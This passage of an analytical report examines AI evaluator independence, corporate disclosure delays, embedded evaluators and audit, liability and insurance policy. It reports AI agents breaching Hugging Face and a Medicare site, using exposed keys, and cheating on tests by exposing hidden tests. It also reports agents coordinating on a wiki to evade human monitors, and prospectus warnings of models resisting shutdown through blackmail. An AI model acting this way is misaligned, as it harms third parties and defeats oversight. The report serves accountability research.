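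Several of the people who wrote the paper work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo. They may have an interest in emphasising the problem, since their employers would benefit from more secure funding and a legal right of access. But they also know from experience how these arrangements work, and they are admitting a weakness in their own organisations.

### Whether anyone has shown the bias

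None of this evidence shows that AI evaluators favour the companies they depend on. Duflo and colleagues studied pollution auditors, and Becker and Milbourn studied rating agencies. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on AI evaluators as a risk but don't measure whether it has changed any results. The comparison with Gujarat makes bias plausible, but the 80% fall in false reports there can't be used to estimate how often AI evaluators soften their findings, since they may do so much less often or hardly at all.

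Evaluators have published findings that companies could not have welcomed, such as METR's on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and UK AISI's on Astra's attacks outside a simulated exercise. Both evaluators still had access to OpenAI's models afterwards. This is good evidence that evaluators don't publish only what suits the company. It is weaker evidence against subtler bias, because readers can't tell from a published report which tests the evaluator decided not to run or which sentences it toned down.

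Researchers could look for such bias with repeat checks like those in Gujarat. A second team, neither chosen nor paid by the company, would repeat a random sample of evaluations with the same model, access and time. The first team would not know in advance which evaluations would be repeated. If the first team's results were too reassuring about as often as they were too alarming, the cause would probably be ordinary error. The case for bias would be much stronger if the results were usually too reassuring, especially when the evaluator relied heavily on that company for money or access.

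## Findings that are softened, withheld or published late

A company can publish only true statements about a model and still leave readers with a false idea of how safe it is. It can leave out a test, narrow what a review covers, choose a favorable scoring rule, describe a bad result in mild words, or publish late. Each of these choices can also have an innocent reason.

### How a true report can mislead

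Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in April 2025, did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Google told TechCrunch that it omits some results of its dangerous-capability tests from such reports, so readers could not tell whether those results were good or bad. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed that it had dropped two prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always passed them.

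OpenAI asked two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to review the Hugging Face breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out a second break-in, in which agents took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, considers the second break-in much more worrying than the first. OpenAI described it in its own technical report but didn't let outsiders investigate it. People who heard only that independent researchers had examined "the incident" would probably assume the review covered all of it.

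Even so, the narrow review corrected OpenAI's account. OpenAI had first said its agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to cheat, and that most of those involved were trying to get the source code of the software that would grade them.

OpenAI gave its first announcement of the breach a mild title, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). The text was much franker and called the breach an unprecedented cyber incident, but people who saw only the title would not have learned that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

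Publishing a finding late misleads people who have to make decisions before it appears. In May 2026 OpenAI discovered that one of its models had used somebody else's exposed API key (a password for software) while answering a routine question, but it didn't publish this until September. A firm deciding in July whether to let an OpenAI agent browse the internet would not have known about it.

### One model, three scores

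METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can change a result. The model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, Transformer reports. It cheated on some of them, for example by submitting code that exposed the hidden tests. METR had to decide how to count those attempts when estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

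Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a skilled person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, and its estimated time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 80% of the time, and the estimate is above 20 hours. Excluding the five cheating attempts gives a success rate of 60%, but based on only five tasks. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which is why that estimate was so uncertain.

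| How METR counted cheating | Estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | What a reader might believe from this figure alone |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | Sol is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos |
| Left out | 71 hours | Sol can do nearly two working weeks of skilled programming |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Sol can do nearly seven working weeks of skilled programming |

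None of the three figures shows how often Sol cheated, which might matter more than the time horizon to a customer who wants honest work.

To impress customers, a company could publish only the highest figure. To stay below a danger threshold, it could publish only the lowest and truthfully say that METR's standard method had produced it. The highest figure isn't necessarily the right one for a safety decision either, because copying an answer doesn't show that a model could work it out.

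METR published all three. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, though METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

METR also found Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it meant that OpenAI could detect it and was willing to share it. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A system card that reports fewer problems therefore does not always describe a safer model.

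### Missing and late system cards

In 2025 several companies released important models before they had published a system card, and one of these models never got one.

| Model | Released | System card | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 2 February | About three weeks later | OpenAI published its safety work when it extended access to more subscribers |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | About three weeks later | Google called the first release experimental |
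| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | About six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results |

Google's explanation is weak because people were already using the experimental version, and a system card is meant to inform them. OpenAI's explanation is stronger, since a company doesn't need to repeat every test for a minor update. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, and OpenAI itself decides which models count as frontier models. These four cases drew attention because something was missing, so they can't show how often companies publish on time, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5 and its system card on the same day in August 2025.

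A Stanford-led group measures disclosure more systematically in its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checks companies against 100 indicators. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition scored about 41 on average, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Stricter indicators may explain part of the fall. The index also covers subjects such as training data and computing power, so a company can score low without hiding its safety tests. The researchers can count only what companies disclose, so even a high-scoring company may have withheld its worst results.

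### When the companies knew

The incidents of 2026 offer better evidence about timing, because investigators and a parliament have published some of the dates.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face breach. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without knowing that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI said so publicly the next day, five days after Hugging Face's announcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

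OpenAI told the public quickly once it understood what had happened. But it had missed earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and others going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. OpenAI published these facts itself in August and admitted that some of the signals could have led it to respond earlier.

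An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament.

In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked outside companies during tests it ran with Irregular, according to Hindustan Times. The Anadolu Agency dated the earliest of these tests to April. In September Anthropic disclosed another case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to an outside system.

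| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told victims or authorities | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | By 13 July | Warning signs in May and June, the full connection on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May, for about two months | Weeks before 4 September, according to unnamed people | The European Commission received a report on an undisclosed date | 4 September, from researchers and Reuters |
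| OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare site | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI model uses an exposed key | By 25 May | 25 May | No public date | 16 September, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first test incidents | From April | No public date | No public date | Late July, from Anthropic |

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach after nearly eight weeks, while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It then waited 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site. OpenAI attributed that wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The European Union's AI Act, which didn't apply to this case, gives makers of the riskiest models 15 days to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and two days for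 the most severe.

OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox for tips about security flaws and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The email contained the main facts, including that the model had read internal files and created a test file on the server. But nobody at the agency opened it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. If OpenAI had begun the email by saying that its agent had broken into a government server, the news would probably have reached the office sooner.

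The breach did little damage. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The delay was more serious because the flaw was real, as Services Australia confirmed on 15 September, and anyone else who found it could have used it while OpenAI was checking its facts.

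### Whether OpenAI knew of other incidents

DseWiki is a little-used German programming wiki that anyone can edit. The Nightingale collective, a group of researchers, found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits there and used the pages to share ways to cheat on tasks and avoid human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup. The researchers believe OpenAI knew about this and kept quiet.

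*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) cites two people familiar with the matter who say that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. About half of the agents' accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI. The edits also stopped abruptly after visits that the researchers connected to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

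OpenAI's own reply is stronger evidence than any of these. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company wrote that it had considered the wiki incident "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI could hardly have classified the incident without knowing about it, but it did not say when it found out, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it waited.

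OpenAI said in its defence that it had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question and described it in system cards, while it treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. It had published some early signs that agents were using the internet in unintended ways. It also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting incidents like this one. The Next Web objects that OpenAI published categories of risk, such as Astra's ability to evade oversight, while withholding specific cases. The criticism is fair, because website owners wouldn't know from a general warning to look for damage, and outside researchers would have nothing to check.

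The researchers' claim is less certain for other sites. On 9 September, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman described further cases that they said OpenAI had kept quiet for months. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki run by a high school teacher. Other agents used exposed keys they had found online to get crime statistics from an FBI website, though the statistics were meant for the public. The researchers inferred from traces on these sites that OpenAI had built the agents, and they can't show when OpenAI discovered each case.

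On 28 July, OpenAI updated its description of the Hugging Face breach to say that its models had used a few outside accounts during other tests, and that it had found nothing else of comparable severity. After the breach, two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar incidents. One of them, Pat Ryan, said it refused to answer.

On 16 September, twelve days after the wiki story, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six incident reports. According to the discovery dates listed in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had known of some of the incidents since 25 May, almost four months earlier. The broader claim that OpenAI knew of incidents it had not made public is therefore correct, regardless of what it knew about the chemistry wiki.

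Under the new framework, OpenAI can publish an incident before it has fixed the cause, which should reduce delays. But *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, reports that employees take incidents to the company's senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The article notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

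### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares in the United States must tell investors about risks that could matter to their decision. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns in its prospectus, for example, that a model could resist being shut down or use blackmail to keep running.

No equally broad duty protects the public. American law does not require OpenAI to disclose incidents such as the takeover of the wiki, and California's law on "critical" incidents has a high threshold. The European report on the wiki went to a regulator, which confirmed receiving it but would not say when.

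A prospectus mostly describes what could go wrong, while a system card gives results for a particular model, so someone who wants to know how often Claude misbehaves will learn more from its system card. Anyone, investor or not, can read both. But the company must not leave out of the prospectus anything that would significantly affect its value. A few days of unauthorised edits to a teacher's website, though they would matter to the teacher, would hardly affect the value of a trillion-dollar company.

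Chakravorti compared Anthropic's prospectus with a list of 103 AI risks and harms that he helped compile. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and loss of skills not at all. He proposes that the company publish a second document on the harms to everyone else. Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The risk of litigation gives the company a commercial reason to say less, even if nobody there wants to mislead anyone.

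### Restraints on staff

The best-documented restraint on employees of an AI company is the exit agreement that OpenAI used until 2024. In May of that year Vox revealed that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, and OpenAI removed it and released most former employees from their promises. The company said it had never taken anyone's shares, but the threat alone could have kept people silent.

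In 2026 the allegations concerned current staff. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine the behaviour of the company's agents more broadly, but others, including legal advisers, resisted. Nolan describes a more serious complaint, that executives pressured employees to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged the investigation or pressured anyone. All the accusers were anonymous, and no internal message confirms either version. The resistance to a wider investigation could also have been an ordinary disagreement about priorities during a crisis.

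An employee of an AI company who wants to publish a particular test result or describe an incident usually needs the employer's permission. Employees do criticise AI companies in public, but an opinion about AI in general reveals no company secret. In September, for example, Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, wrote while still working there that he saw more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade.

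### Good reasons to withhold

Some findings would help criminals if published. Publishing the exact prompt that made a model explain how to produce a pathogen would be more dangerous than the fault itself. Disclosing a security flaw can also help criminals, at least until someone repairs it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a widely used software tool, and OpenAI told the tool's maker about it privately. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, agree that companies should keep many details confidential.

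An early report can also be wrong. OpenAI changed its account of the Hugging Face breach several times as it learned more. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that such corrections aren't a sign of bad reporting as long as the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each point. A company that expects ridicule for every correction will wait until it is certain, which may take months.

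Victims may also want time before a breach is made public. The messages from Canberra show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready, so OpenAI isn't to blame for all of the two weeks between its email and the prime minister's announcement.

Each of these reasons justifies withholding only some things for some time. A company can leave out a dangerous pathogen recipe and still report that the model produced one. It has reason to keep an unrepaired flaw from the public while telling the system's owner immediately. Security therefore can't explain the 29 days before the Medicare email, since an earlier warning would have let the owner begin repairs sooner. The unfinished investigation is a better explanation, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning with the facts it had and added the rest later.

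### Do the omissions favour the company?

Readers can rarely tell from a single omission why a company left a result out. They can learn more from a series of omissions, because a company that withholds results for safety reasons should sometimes withhold ones that would have made it look good. If each omission were equally likely to help or hurt the company's image, all ten out of ten would help it only about once in a thousand cases. Eight or more would help it about 5% of the time, so that pattern is weaker evidence that the company was protecting its image.

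Outsiders can't run this test fairly with the omissions they know about, because journalists search for hidden bad news and nobody complains when a company forgets to publish a good result. Incidents are also almost always bad news, so a delay in reporting one spares the company some embarrassment, whatever the reason for the delay.

A fairer test would have someone with access to the company's internal records draw 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable findings at random and check how many the company published, and how soon. Suppose it had published 80 of the favourable findings within a month but only 50 of the unfavourable ones. Unfavourable findings may more often contain details that would help an attacker, so the tester would then compare findings that were equally sensitive and equally certain. If the gap disappeared, security or caution would explain it, but if it remained, the company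 would be favouring good news, intentionally or not.

Nobody has published such a test of an AI company. Rougher evidence comes from who first told the public about the incidents in the table. Three of OpenAI's four first became public through Hugging Face, the outside researchers and the Australian government. OpenAI published the fourth itself, but only after the wiki story had put it under pressure. However, its August report on the Hugging Face breach contained facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover, such as the ignored alarm of 27 June and training runs that had rewarded agents for breaking out of their tests. Anthropic announced its first test incidents itself, about ten days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, but outsiders can't tell whether it acted promptly without knowing when it discovered them.

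## Changing who pays for, chooses and publishes the tests

In Gujarat, false pollution reports fell by about 80% after researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings repeated. Similar changes for AI evaluators would reduce a company's power to choose its testers and control their findings. They would do much less about harm to people outside the company or the commercial cost of delaying a release, which need other remedies.

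### Who could pay and choose the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to auditee-pays, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Insurers could pay for audits, or business customers could in fields where mistakes are especially dangerous. A regulator could run a common fund, or an industry body or independent organisation could collect a levy from every AI company.

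Each payer would want something different from an audit. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to want accurate results. A hospital that buys a model cares about errors in its patients' records, but has less reason to pay for tests of whether the model helps cybercriminals attack others. A regulator's fund has nothing to sell, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow could give the fund too little money.

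A levy wouldn't have to be large. If a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a levy of 0.01% on a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue would raise $4 million, enough for six to 13 audits. The greater danger is that AI companies would control the body that spends the money. If they could cut a harsh evaluator's budget, the evaluator would depend on the whole industry instead of on one company.

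The fund would also have to assign the evaluators, since a company could otherwise pick a lenient one. Random assignment is harder for AI than for factories because evaluators specialise. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so a fund might have only two or three qualified candidates for a particular test. A company could guess who they were and offer all of them consulting work. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving between an AI company and its auditor.

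Limits on repeat contracts look weaker. An evaluator that can't be rehired has less reason to please the company. But Gujarat's old three-year limit didn't stop false reports, and factories could still pick a lenient replacement. A strict limit would also waste time in AI testing, because each new team would have to learn how the company's systems work.

Having a second team repeat some of the evaluations is more promising. In an earlier example, an evaluator gained by softening a report only if the chance of being caught was below 4%. If the second team repeated one evaluation in five and noticed a softened finding half the time, that chance would be 10%. The repeats would add about a fifth to the cost of evaluation, and the company would have to keep an exact copy of the tested model. Somebody would also have to punish dishonest evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of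 auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. They don't recommend a particular way of paying for audits, because few studies have compared the alternatives.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an independent evaluator can do a superficial audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column gives their view in January 2026.

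| Level | Duration | What the auditors can do | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system, switch off its safety filters and see a little internal information | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Read samples of training logs and records of decisions, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests | By mid-2026 |
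| 3, high | Several years | Inspect the internals of all models and examine any area of concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Check the company's models, computers and management for active deception | Not yet |

At the first two levels, auditors can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to uncover fraud. A level 1 auditor mostly has to trust the company's description of how it trained the model. At level 2, the auditor can rerun some of the company's tests and check whether customers are using the same model the company submitted. The paper recommends level 1 for advanced AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading companies.

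Published audit levels would help outsiders tell deep testing from shallow. A bank could see that one supplier had a level 2 audit and another only level 1, without understanding the tests. But the level doesn't show whether the results were good. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. In that case, an advertisement that mentioned only the level would mislead buyers.

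An accurate audit of one model can also be misleading about the company as a whole. A public chatbot might be well controlled while an unreleased model with access to far more of the company's computers is not. An audit of ChatGPT alone would have missed the agents that breached Hugging Face. Audits can also become outdated quickly, because a company can change a safety filter or give a model a new tool the day after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

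### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators can't learn from a model's answers.

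Anthropic and OpenAI then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two unnamed people said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival.

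Anthropic's agreement with METR came first, in October. METR's researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI announced its four pilots on 16 November. The terms of three of the agreements differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Size or length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
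| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic can't block reports, but can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff approved by OpenAI | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
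| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI, and OpenAI can request other removals |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce wants the pilot to succeed and hopes for a longer one in 2027, so its statement is good evidence that OpenAI had not yet kept Altman's promise.

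The limits on conversations may matter most. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to tell Apollo under those conditions. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the evaluations over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

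Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's terms as quoted by Mowshowitz. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company refuse to confirm something damaging, although Apollo can then tell readers that it refused. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold material for security reasons or to protect intellectual property. Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

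Transluce can't tell the public what it finds in models that OpenAI uses only internally, although some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. It will give its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a bad finding, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI approves the evaluators' staff. OpenAI can screen Transluce's team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but OpenAI could also use them as excuses to exclude a critic. Mother Jones has its own conflict of interest, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but most of the terms it criticises appear in the evaluators' own announcements.

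The evaluators won the right to describe the restrictions placed on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the agreement, and Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Refusing access then hurts the company, since readers can ask what it was protecting, but the harm may be small if few people read the reports.

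Embedding evaluators doesn't remove financial dependence either. Anthropic's first announced evaluator was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power.

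Even an evaluator that takes no money can become dependent on one company. Reuters reports that the companies discussed banning evaluators embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would do little harm if it applied only to individual researchers, but if it covered whole organisations, each would depend on a single company for access.

Some early results suggest that deeper access works. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published its original review, a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and a list of the differences, so readers could see how its judgement had changed after it saw the planned corrections. These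 cases show that evaluators with inside access can find faults and still criticise the company in public, but they don't show what the evaluators missed or left out.

### Protection for researchers and staff

Researchers who test a released model without asking the company don't need its goodwill. They also use ordinary accounts, which helps them check whether the company catches misuse, because the company could give special treatment to evaluators it knows. But the tests may break the company's terms of use, and the company could then close their accounts or sue.

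Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are laws or company promises that protect researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice. A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the protection needs conditions, such as requiring researchers to report dangerous faults privately before publishing them. A safe harbour can't give anyone access to an unreleased model, so it can only supplement embedded evaluation.

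Evaluators inside a company depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety. The company said they had violated its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One was Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

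Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But even if the dismissals were fair, other employees may now avoid evaluators. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones.

California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about catastrophic dangers. Private evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so the law may not protect an employee who talks to them. Legislators could add accredited evaluators who have promised to keep trade secrets confidential. Companies can also act without a new law. Anthropic already encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who study alignment risks.

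### Audit laws and the White House accord

A company can refuse to renew a voluntary agreement when it expires. A law can take away that choice, but its strength depends on who picks the auditor, who sees the audit results and what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, makers of powerful general-purpose models choose their own outside evaluators and send a safety report to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act also lets the European Commission examine a model or appoint experts to do so.

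| Arrangement | Who picks the examiner | Who sees the findings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission examination under the AI Act | The Commission | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | The AI Office, in the company's report | The same fines if the company breaks the Act |
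| White House accord | The company | Not settled in September 2026 | None in law |

For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.2 billion. If delay costs $28 million a day, the rough estimate for OpenAI, that fine equals the cost of about 43 days of delay. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is less than the cost of an hour's delay at the same rate. A company that cared only about money could treat such a fine as a minor business expense.

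Illinois's annual independent audits are due to begin in 2028. Yearly audits work well for checking things that change slowly, such as who can overrule the safety staff, but less well for individual models, because a company can release and replace a model between audits. Gujarat's yearly audits were also compulsory but produced unreliable reports, and any law that lets a company choose and pay its auditor could have the same result.

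California legislators have proposed a registry of AI auditors. A registry can make it easier to check auditors' records and exclude dishonest auditors, but a company could still choose the most lenient one listed.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but CNBC reports that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Critics compare such self-policing to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis.

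The accord is mostly self-governance, because each company chooses its auditor and nobody can fine it for breaking its commitments. Industry support alone doesn't make a rule self-governance. AI companies might support a strict law because it would bind their rivals too, and their engineers know things that legislators don't. The accord can still help by making a broken promise more embarrassing.

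### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability can increase the share of the harm that a company bears. Courts or legislators could make it easier for victims to win damages, for example by not requiring them to prove that the company was careless. In the testing-time example, raising the company's share from 0.2 to 0.5 lengthens its testing from about 32 days to 50, which is still short of the 64 days the public would want. The expected harm at release falls from $200 million to $80 million.

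This works only if victims can find the responsible company. Liability can also make companies test for too long. If delay costs society $10 million a day, the best length of testing in the example is 32 days. The extra 18 days would prevent $120 million of harm but cost society about $183 million.

When a disaster is larger than the company, higher liability makes little difference, because the company can't pay. Compulsory insurance could help. Suppose a disaster would cost $200 billion and has a one-in-200 chance, so the expected harm is again $1 billion. A start-up worth $10 billion would bear 5% of that harm and test for about four days. If it also had to carry $100 billion of insurance, and its premium fell in proportion to the risk, it would in effect bear 55% and test for about 52 days. The same insurance would cover only about 1% of a $10 trillion disaster, too little to make any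 testing for that danger worthwhile to the company.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Suppose the company that bears half of the harm buys full insurance for its share. If its premium is the same however long it tests, testing saves it no money. If the insurer notices only half of the improvement from testing and lowers the premium to match, the company tests for about 37 days instead of the 50 it would choose without insurance.

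*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. An insurer can inspect a company, make it pay the first part of every loss, charge more for risky models or refuse to insure them. But insurers have sometimes underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with disasters that harm people other than a company's own customers, because the market gives companies too little reason to prevent them.

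Trout therefore proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer owned by the AI companies it covers. Each company would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to want strict inspections. Cover from a company's own subsidiary would not count, because the company would still bear the risk. Trout works for an AI insurance firm that could benefit from such a law, although the firm didn't fund the research. Anthropic warns that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which is a serious objection to any large insurance requirement.

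### A minimum testing window

A minimum testing window for all companies would keep any one of them from losing market position by testing for that long. In the earlier example of two rivals, each chose to test for only 14 days. If the law required both to test for 32 days, each company's total cost would fall from $127 million to $104 million, and the expected harm from each model would fall from $500 million to $200 million. A company could therefore support the requirement even if it would not test for 32 days unless its rival had to do the same.

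Tsoy's model provides some theoretical support. In it, a legal minimum level of safety increases investment in safety, though a very strict minimum could reduce profits so much that customers adopt AI more slowly or a provider leaves the market. Tsoy contrasts this model with an earlier one by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak regulation could backfire. The earlier model did not directly include competition among the firms that use the AI. Neither model covers a minimum testing time.

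A waiting period doesn't guarantee deep testing, since a company could let the four weeks pass without testing the model. The period should therefore start only when evaluators have the agreed access to a nearly final model, and restart if the company changes the model substantially. Urgent repairs need an exception. Without one, the rule would have delayed the replacement of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. The EU's Code of Practice already has criteria for models that are "similarly safe" to earlier ones, and regulators could adapt them to exempt minor updates.

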